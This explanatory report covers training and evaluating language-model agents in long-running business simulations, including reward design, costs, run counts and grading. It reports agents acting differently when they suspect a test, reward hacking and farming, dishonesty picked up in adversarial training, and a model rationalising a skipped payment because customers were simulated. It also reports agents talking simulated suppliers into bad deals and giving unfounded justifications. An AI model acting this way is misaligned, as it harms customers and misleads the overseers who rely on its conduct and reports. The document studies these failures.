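The trained agent withdrew protection much less often, which is the best available evidence that such training can make a language model more consistent about preventing lasting damage. The other improvements are less certain. The difference in profit is $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133. Large losses occurred in three runs against one, but a gap at least that big would occur more than half the time if training had no effect. If the true rates of large losses were 25% and 8%, researchers would need nearly 80 runs of each agent for a good chance of detecting the difference.

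Both versions of Qwen had instructions to protect every customer from the first day, so the trained agent learned to follow a cautious rule rather than discover one. The researchers had worked out the rules from records of earlier runs. On the fifth business, new instructions alone reduced average shortfalls from 513 kg per run to 8 kg. After training, the average was 16 kg.

Permanent protection can also cost money. On the fifth business, the new rules improved the result by $10,616 in runs where customers reacted but reduced it by $9,346 in normal runs. If those were the only two kinds of business, the rules would raise the average result only if customers reacted in more than about 47% of them.

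On the sixth business, the trained agent spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. Most of these purchases were avoidable because cheaper wholesale offers were available on credit. Although the trained agent was careful with its customers, in five of its 12 runs it ran too short of money to pay for the protection it had promised. An instruction that limited how much stock to hold may have contributed.

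### Why the lesson is hard to learn

A loss that appears weeks after a mistake is hard to trace. Suppose an early mistake lowers the final balance by $500, while luck and other decisions make balances vary with a standard deviation of $5,000. About 800 runs with the mistake and 800 without it would be needed for the difference to equal two standard errors. If all runs start from the same saved state and have the same random events, the standard deviation might fall to $1,000, and 32 runs of each kind would be enough. Restoring saved states therefore makes learning much more efficient, but the agent then practises in a world where someone can undo its losses.

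Scoring each decision separately can teach an agent the wrong thing, even though it looks like an easier solution. Bansal and colleagues first rewarded their agent for good decisions about restocking onions. Its scores on those decisions rose while the whole business's profit fell. The reward left out delivery fees, spoilage and shared cash, so it encouraged orders too large for the business to handle. In some early versions, the warehouse turned away as many as 306 cases per run.

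Ruin is hard to learn from for a different reason, which is that a reasonably competent agent seldom experiences it. If 2% of runs end in bankruptcy, a batch of 16 runs has a 72% chance of containing no bankruptcies. If the agent improves and only 0.2% go bankrupt, the chance rises to 97%. Training then provides almost no reminders of the danger, and the agent can begin to forget it, as Lipton and colleagues described.

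A very large penalty for failure does not necessarily help. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues used profit in dollars as the reward and gave a score of about −$65,000 to any run that broke off because of a malformed command or an overlong answer. Suppose one run in a group of four breaks off and the other three lose $20,000 each. The algorithm compares each run with the average of the other three. For a run that lost $20,000, that average is −$35,000, so the algorithm treats the run as $15,000 better than expected and reinforces it. The agent can learn that any result is good as long as the run does not break off. Over four updates, the share of runs that this agent completed fell from 100% to 69%, while the agent trained with a 0-or-1 score still completed 94%.

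The 0-or-1 score has the same weakness as a cap on the probability of ruin, in that an agent that expects to miss the target has nothing to lose by gambling. This makes the decline in large losses after training more surprising, which is another reason to do more runs before relying on that result.

A useful lesson may still depend on details of the simulator. In one condition of SMB Bench, the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable after day 21. In the fifth business, another supplier could also deliver in one day, and the trained agent reduced the bad supplier's share of its orders from 64% to 47%. In the sixth, the reliable alternatives took two days, and the bad supplier's share rose from 67% to 75%, although the agent recorded that it was cancelling 15 to 20% of orders. The businesses all used the same software and sold similar goods, so a hospital pharmacy or a code repository would be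 a much harder test of transfer.

### The training that Anthropic removed

Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, provides indirect evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and dropped it for Opus 4.8. The company thinks this change explains both the new model's better conduct and its weaker results in Vending-Bench 2.

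If this explanation is right, training can make a model more careful with its own money, since Opus 4.7 lost far less to fraudulent suppliers. But it was also more willing to deceive others, so the training did not produce a general concern about causing losses. A model that practises against dishonest opponents may learn to use tricks as well as expect them.

The two models probably differ in other ways, and Anthropic does not describe the training environments in enough detail to show whether losses in them persisted. The gap also depends on the effort setting. At "Max", Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992, nearly $8,000 behind Opus 4.7, but at "High" it finished with $5,787, about $2,200 behind. The missing training may therefore have had a much smaller effect than the headline result suggests. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without the business exercises and compare the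 two versions at several effort settings.

Anthropic is working on new training to improve the model's business skills while keeping it ethical. If this succeeds, it will show that the dishonesty came from the old exercises and that a model can learn to avoid scams without becoming dishonest.

### "Part of the simulation anyway"

When Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment in one of Andon Labs' business simulations, it reasoned that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This was true, and no real person would have lost money. The remark could therefore have come from a model that would pay real customers, or from one that wanted to keep the money and was looking for an excuse.

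Andon Labs leans towards the second interpretation. It argues that models want to do whatever their training rewarded but avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they find justifications. Fable 5's reversal on price-fixing gives this some support, though Andon Labs cautions against concluding too much from one evaluation.

Believing that it is in a simulation can also make an agent more restrained. Andon Labs links some of Opus 4.8's refusals to collude with its guesses about which punishments the simulation might contain. The same belief can therefore make an agent careless about simulated customers but careful about simulated penalties. Training in an obvious simulation could reinforce both habits, and neither would reliably predict how the agent treats real customers.

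Making simulations more convincing is difficult. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be artificial tests. The model easily recognised fully simulated sessions, although more work had gone into their realism than into that of most other alignment tests that Anthropic had seen. It had more trouble with sessions that continued real coding work in a functioning software environment. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could tell real data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

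When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. This is somewhat reassuring, but recognising a test may affect behaviour more in a business game where the agent is told to maximise its balance and the customers are obviously artificial.

Andon Labs' answer is to test agents in the real world. On a slide from its 2026 talk, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the company said that models behave differently in simulation and listed more realistic simulations and real deployments as possible remedies. If an agent running a real shop skips a payment, a person is left short of money even if the agent believes it is in a simulation.

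Real deployments are too few and too slow for most training. By August 2025, Andon Labs' machines had used six models and served just over 500 people. Researchers also cannot replay a real month with a different decision, and it would be wrong to run a test designed to provoke harmful mistakes on people who had not agreed to it.

An agent in a real setting may also believe it is in a simulation. In the AI Village, Gemini 3 Pro referred to a simulation while using a real email account. An agent that has learned to treat simulated damage as harmless is most dangerous when it mistakes a real setting for a simulation. Real shops are therefore better for testing whether caution learned in simulation carries over than for teaching caution.

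### Care, fear of penalties and skill at one game

An agent that finishes training with far fewer lasting losses may have learned to care about damage, including damage to other people. It may instead have learned to avoid whatever lowers its score, or to play one simulator well, for example by memorising which kinds of supplier cheat. These agents would look equally prudent in their training environment but would probably behave differently elsewhere.

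| Change to the test | Agent that cares about damage | Agent that avoids penalties | Agent skilled at one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of business, same penalties | Careful | Careful once it knows the penalties | Careless |
| Same business, penalties removed | Careful | Careless once it knows | Probably careful from habit |
| New kind of business, no penalties | Careful | Careless | Careless |

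The most informative test is therefore to put an agent in an unfamiliar setting where it can harm someone else without affecting its own score. Researchers could also vary the price of preventing the harm. Suppose a shipment has a 5% chance of damaging $100 worth of a customer's property, so the expected damage is $5, and the agent can pay for an inspection that removes the risk. An agent that weighs the customer's losses equally with its own should pay up to $5 for the inspection, and one that gives them half the weight should pay up to $2.50. An agent that only avoids penalties should pay nothing.

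The test would count only cases in which the agent knew about the risk. In SMB Bench, many agents did not connect falling orders with their own shortfalls, and they may have been unobservant rather than indifferent. The instructions should also let the agent spend money on other people's behalf, because even a caring agent would be hard to recognise if it had been told to maximise profit above all else. The agent also has to believe that the damage is real. If it refuses to pay for the inspection because it thinks the customer is a program, researchers learn little about how it would treat a person.

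None of the existing evidence passes this test. The trained Qwen agent was given a new business, but in the same simulator and with the same penalty for neglecting customers. Opus 4.7 was wary of scammers but did not pay refunds, which suggests skill or self-protection more than care. GPT-5.5 was willing to pay refunds, which looks more like care but could also be a habit from training as a customer service assistant. There is no evidence that GPT-5.5 learned this from lasting losses.

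## What these environments cost to build, run and grade

To show whether agents learn prudence from lasting losses, an experiment would need many long runs in several markets, with a record of each careless decision. Cost is probably one reason nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The developer has to pay for the simulator, the model's tokens, and a person or program to judge what the agent did.

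### Building a world that keeps its history

An environment that resets after every task needs a starting state and a way to check the result. A persistent simulator must also keep its accounts consistent over thousands of steps. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) simulates an online shop hour by hour for a year, or 8,760 steps. Each sale creates a separate order, which the customer may later cancel, return or review badly. The software has to store the order's costs, deadlines and hidden outcome until that outcome occurs. If a bug paid one refund twice, the extra money would finance later purchases and distort the rest of the year.

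Chen and colleagues gave each part of CEO-Bench its own sequence of random numbers. If all the parts shared one sequence, an agent that paid for an extra market study would use up a number and might change next month's demand. With separate sequences, market research reveals new customer groups in the same order on every run with the same seed, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

Counterparties also need a memory. In E-Commerce Bench, each supplier keeps the same hidden minimum price for a product all year, and the language model that writes its messages receives a record of the supplier's past deals. A supplier becomes firmer with an agent that concedes quickly.

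The designer must also prevent farming, in which an agent repeats a trick to collect money or reward without doing the job. In an online store, for example, an agent could list many nearly identical products and collect the usual demand for each. Fan and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much each category and store can sell. In one example, promotions and other factors raised an accessory's expected daily sales to 128 units, and these limits cut them to 9. An agent might also sell poor goods just before the end so that the returns arrive too late to count. In MerchantBench, new sales stop after a year, but the simulation continues until every open order has settled.

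Shi and colleagues took daily demand for 98,843 products from a Chinese wholesale platform, which makes the market more realistic. But sales records don't show how many people would have bought at another price. The simulator fills this gap by multiplying the recorded demand by

(price / reference price)^(−ε),

where ε is an assumed elasticity. If ε is 1.5, a price 20% above the reference cuts sales to 76% of the recorded level. If the true elasticity is 3, sales would fall to 58%, and an agent that had learned to raise prices in the simulator would lose money in the real market.

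### Suppliers that an agent can talk into a bad deal

A designer who uses a language model to play the suppliers doesn't have to foresee every offer, because the model can respond to almost any message. But the agent may persuade the model to accept terms that no real company would. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because its simulated suppliers can reward unrealistic promises. Fan and colleagues warn that an eloquent agent could talk a supplier below its own minimum price, which would make the benchmark a test of how well the agent manipulates language models. Training in such an environment would reinforce whatever pleas had won low prices.

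E-Commerce Bench avoids this by using fixed rules to make suppliers' decisions and a language model only to word their messages. If that model misstates a price, the software refuses the sale. The agent writes freely but puts its offers in a fixed format that the code can read.

Coded rules limit an agent to the options in the code, so it cannot agree on payment in instalments, for example, unless the code allows it. The wording of messages also still varies between runs, which matters because some fraudulent suppliers quote normal prices and reveal themselves only by what they write. Persuadable suppliers can also be realistic. The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop gave away goods, and real companies may increasingly let language models handle their sales.

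### What developers pay for an environment

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that website copies used to train agents often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Contracts often cost six or seven figures per quarter.

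None of these prices is for a simulated business year. A simulator for one doesn't need a convincing copy of a website if the agent works through text commands, but its economy must stay plausible under strategies its designers never tried. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said their main worry about quality was reward hacking, which means scoring well without really doing the task. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Over a simulated year, an agent has more time to find a loophole than it would in a shorter task, and can gain more by exploiting one.

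The code for YC-Bench, MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench is public, so a developer can start with it for free. However, future models may be trained on this code, as Claude Fable 5.2 apparently was on parts of the Vending-Bench demand formula.

### Tokens, hours and dollars

The table shows how much work and money a single run takes. The ranges cover the different models that each team tested.

| Environment | Simulated time | Reported use per run |
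|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (2025) | up to 2,000 messages | about 25 million tokens, 5 to 10 hours |
| YC-Bench | one year | 1.8 to 16.7 million tokens, 3 to 70 minutes, $0.41 to $86.07 |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | $1.19 to $348.49 for a model's best run |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | 1,023 to 3,668 tool calls |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | 660 to 7,257 tool calls |

More expensive runs don't always produce much better results. In YC-Bench, He and colleagues paid $86.07 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 and $7.62 for GLM-5, which earned almost as much. According to *RetailBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 180 days in a simulated supermarket with about a third as many tokens as DeepSeek V4 Pro and finished with a higher net worth.

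A very cheap run may have failed early. In CEO-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash's best run cost $1.19 and ended in bankruptcy on day 150. An agent can also save tokens by neglecting the business. In one MerchantBench set-up, Kimi K2.6 used its tools in only about a tenth of its scheduled work sessions during its least active 30 days.

Much of the expense comes from input tokens. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of buyers and sellers, passes the full conversation to the model at every turn, so longer replies make each later turn more expensive. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-turn conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model processes about 5 million input tokens over the whole run. With 200 turns, it processes about 20 million.

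Long simulations therefore limit how much history the model sees. E-Commerce Bench lets the text grow to 120,000 tokens and then deletes the oldest half, so the model reads about 90,000 tokens at a typical turn. GPT-5.5 averaged 1,306 turns per run, which implies nearly 120 million input tokens per run. Keeping more history would cost more and might not help. When He and colleagues let four models see between 20 and 50 past turns, three did best with 30 and one with 20.

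Training multiplies these costs. Suppose a run produces 80 million output tokens at a list price of $20 per million:

80 × $20 = $1,600.

An algorithm that compares 16 rollouts from the same starting state would then need $25,600 of output tokens per group, plus input tokens. A hundred groups would cost $2.56 million in output tokens.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made a similar estimate for ordinary tasks. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five training runs. They concluded that developers should spend thousands of dollars creating each task, since a bad one would waste expensive computing. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments and would benefit from such spending, but the argument is stronger for a simulated year. Over five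 training runs, the group of 16 rollouts above would cost $128,000, so a loophole in the simulator would waste much more than a bad ordinary task.

A laboratory that trains its own model pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price. Erdil and colleagues still use the list price, because the laboratory could have sold the same computing to customers. That is reasonable when demand exceeds capacity, but it overstates the cost of chips that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI notes that the cost of reaching any level of capability falls rapidly, so these dollar figures will soon be out of date. Cheaper tokens may not make the experiments cheaper, however, if developers spend the savings on longer runs.

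Running time is harder to reduce by spending more money, because the 16 rollouts can run in parallel but each agent has to finish one day before it starts the next. If a run takes ten hours and the algorithm waits for the whole group before each update, 100 updates take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Andon Labs averages five runs per model on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard. Suppose the final balances of two models each have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of $2,000, and one model is truly better by $1,000. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level needs

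2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2,000 / 1,000)² ≈ 63 runs per model.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of reaching significance. Because the last term is squared, detecting a difference of $500 would take four times as many runs.

With five runs per model, the tester would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the $1,000 difference. The true difference would have to be about $4,000 for an 80% chance of detection. At $1,600 a run, using enough runs to detect the $1,000 difference reliably would cost $201,600, not counting input tokens. The same number of runs in YC-Bench would cost less than $1,000 with GLM-5, which is a good reason to use a cheaper simulation when it is adequate for the question.

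Runs of the same model often differ by more than in this example. In E-Commerce Bench, Fable 5 finished about ¥103,000 ahead of GPT-5.5 on average, but their standard deviations were ¥188,000 and ¥689,000. Confirming a true gap of that size would take nearly 400 runs of each model. In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max had the highest average, ¥59,460, about ¥6,500 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. But its three runs had a standard deviation of about ¥33,000, five times its lead.

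Using the same simulated market for every run removes some of the luck, but the model's own choices still vary. All CEO-Bench runs used the same random seed, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's results ranged from a large profit to bankruptcy. To find out whether a model is also careful in other markets, a tester has to vary the seed, which reintroduces the luck that the fixed market removed.

Reporting only the best run makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues use each model's best run in their main ranking, although they also publish all three. The supermarket study selects the run that survived longest. If balances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2,000, the best of three runs will on average be about $1,700 above the model's true mean. With a standard deviation of $500, the gap is about $420. Ranking by best run therefore favours erratic models, which a test of prudence should penalise.

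The software around the model also affects the score. In MerchantBench, a framework with built-in planning and memory raised final assets by 53% on average compared with a minimal one, and nearly tripled them for Qwen3.7-Max. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their developers' coding software, both did worse. A tester who changes the model and the framework together cannot tell which caused the difference.

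### Grading prudence

Grading a final balance costs almost nothing, because the software only has to read a number. Grading prudence costs more, because someone has to find the risks the agent took, including those that turned out well.

A simulator can help with grading by keeping a ledger that the agent never sees. E-Commerce Bench has a record of which suppliers are fraudulent, so it can add up what the agent paid them. It also separates returns caused by the agent's high prices from those that would have happened anyway. A similar ledger could record unpaid refunds, customers' losses and false statements about prices. Once built, the ledger adds almost nothing to the cost of a run.

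A ledger records only what its designer thought to include, and measurements of rare mistakes are noisy. For 15 of the 18 models in E-Commerce Bench, the standard deviation of the share of spending that went to fraudsters was larger than the average share. If the standard deviation equals the average, it takes about 63 runs of each model to detect that one sends fraudsters a 50% larger share of its spending than another.

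Reading transcripts can reveal mistakes that nobody expected, but it is slow. GPT-5.5's runs in E-Commerce Bench averaged about 3.6 million tokens, or roughly 2.7 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 180 hours to read one run. Reviewers could save time by reading only the messages around large payments, complaints and sudden losses, but they would miss risks that caused no visible trouble.

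A second language model can read everything, but it makes mistakes. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, ten of which contain a lie. A model judge that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest messages will flag nine lies and about 20 honest messages, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. A person can check 29 messages quickly, so this judge is useful for finding suspicious passages, but using it as a training reward would mostly penalize honest messages.

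A judge also has to look at what the agent did, not only its reasoning. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave an example in his 2026 talk *Vending-Bench*. A listener asked one of the company's AI-run radio stations for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. In some later tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash noted this history and the need for care, then played the song anyway. A judge that gave credit for expressing concern would have scored those runs too high.

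### Starting late and branching

A tester can study how an agent deals with damage by starting the run after some has already happened, with little cash, two angry customers and a supplier who has begun to deliver less than was ordered. If tokens are spread evenly over the year, a 30-day run would cost about $130, compared with $1,600 for the full year. Starting the shop close to insolvency also makes failure common enough to study, since it may happen in one run out of three.

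These short runs cannot test whether the agent would have avoided the trouble. The agent also inherits notes and promises, which it may treat differently from its own. The nearer end date strengthens the end-of-horizon effect, unless the final score includes the value of the remaining customers and debts.

The Business Arena software already allows branching, which means running the simulation more than once from the same saved moment with a different choice each time, such as a large order from an untested supplier or a small trial order. The saved state has to include the agent's notes and recent messages, the counterparties' memories and the position in each sequence of random numbers. If any of these is missing, the branches may differ for reasons unrelated to the choice.

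A branch takes little compute if the tester only wants to see what the agent does next. To measure the consequences of a choice at the end of the year, each branch has to run until then, so starting one from January saves little compute. Someone also has to choose which moments to save as starting points. If reviewers choose only moments just before a disaster, they will learn little about the many days when the agent had reason to take a risk and nothing happened.

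### Rewards along the way

MerchantBench gives no reward until the final accounts. An agent could learn faster from smaller rewards during the year, but these can change what it tries to do. For example, an agent rewarded for winning back unhappy customers could earn more by repeatedly annoying customers and apologising.

The designer can avoid this by rewarding changes in an estimate of the business's value. If the estimate falls by five when a customer becomes unhappy and rises by five when the customer returns, the cycle earns nothing. Over the whole run, the rewards add up to

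final value − starting value,

because all the values in between cancel. If the estimate at the end is simply the final cash balance, the best strategy without discounting is the same as with a single terminal reward. YC-Bench's reward, the change in the company's funds at each turn, is a simple version of this.

Daily changes in cash alone are a poor measure of progress, because buying good stock looks like a loss until it sells. A better estimate would include the value of stock, reputation and customer loyalty, but the designer would have to know what these are worth. A bad estimate doesn't change which strategy is best over the full year, but it can slow learning or lead an imperfect algorithm to a worse strategy.

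### Replaying a real shop's history

Andon Labs combines branching with its real businesses by copying an agent's accumulated history and working environment at a chosen moment, then continuing in simulation. It used this method to repeat the song request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none. The real station had received the request only once, whereas the repeated trials give a rough estimate of how often each model would play the song. The estimate is rough because a model that would play it 11% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of not playing it in any of 25 trials.

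Petersson says agents in these copies seem much less aware of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. During the talk, he asked the agents in a fresh copy of the San Francisco store whether they were in a simulation, and the reply described a real shop on Union Street. This is one answer from a live demonstration, and a model may suspect a test without saying so. The effect may also fade as simulated customers replace the real ones in the agent's recent history.

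A shop's history also covers only what the shop actually did. When the team asked GPT-5.5, which had taken over the Stockholm café from Gemini, to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were the best possible because there were no sales at other times, even though the café had never been open then. A replay that tested longer hours would have no sales data for the added hours, so its designers would have to invent the customers. Replays are therefore most reliable for testing an agent's immediate response to a real situation, and less reliable for measuring lasting consequences, which depend on how people would have reacted to something that never happened.
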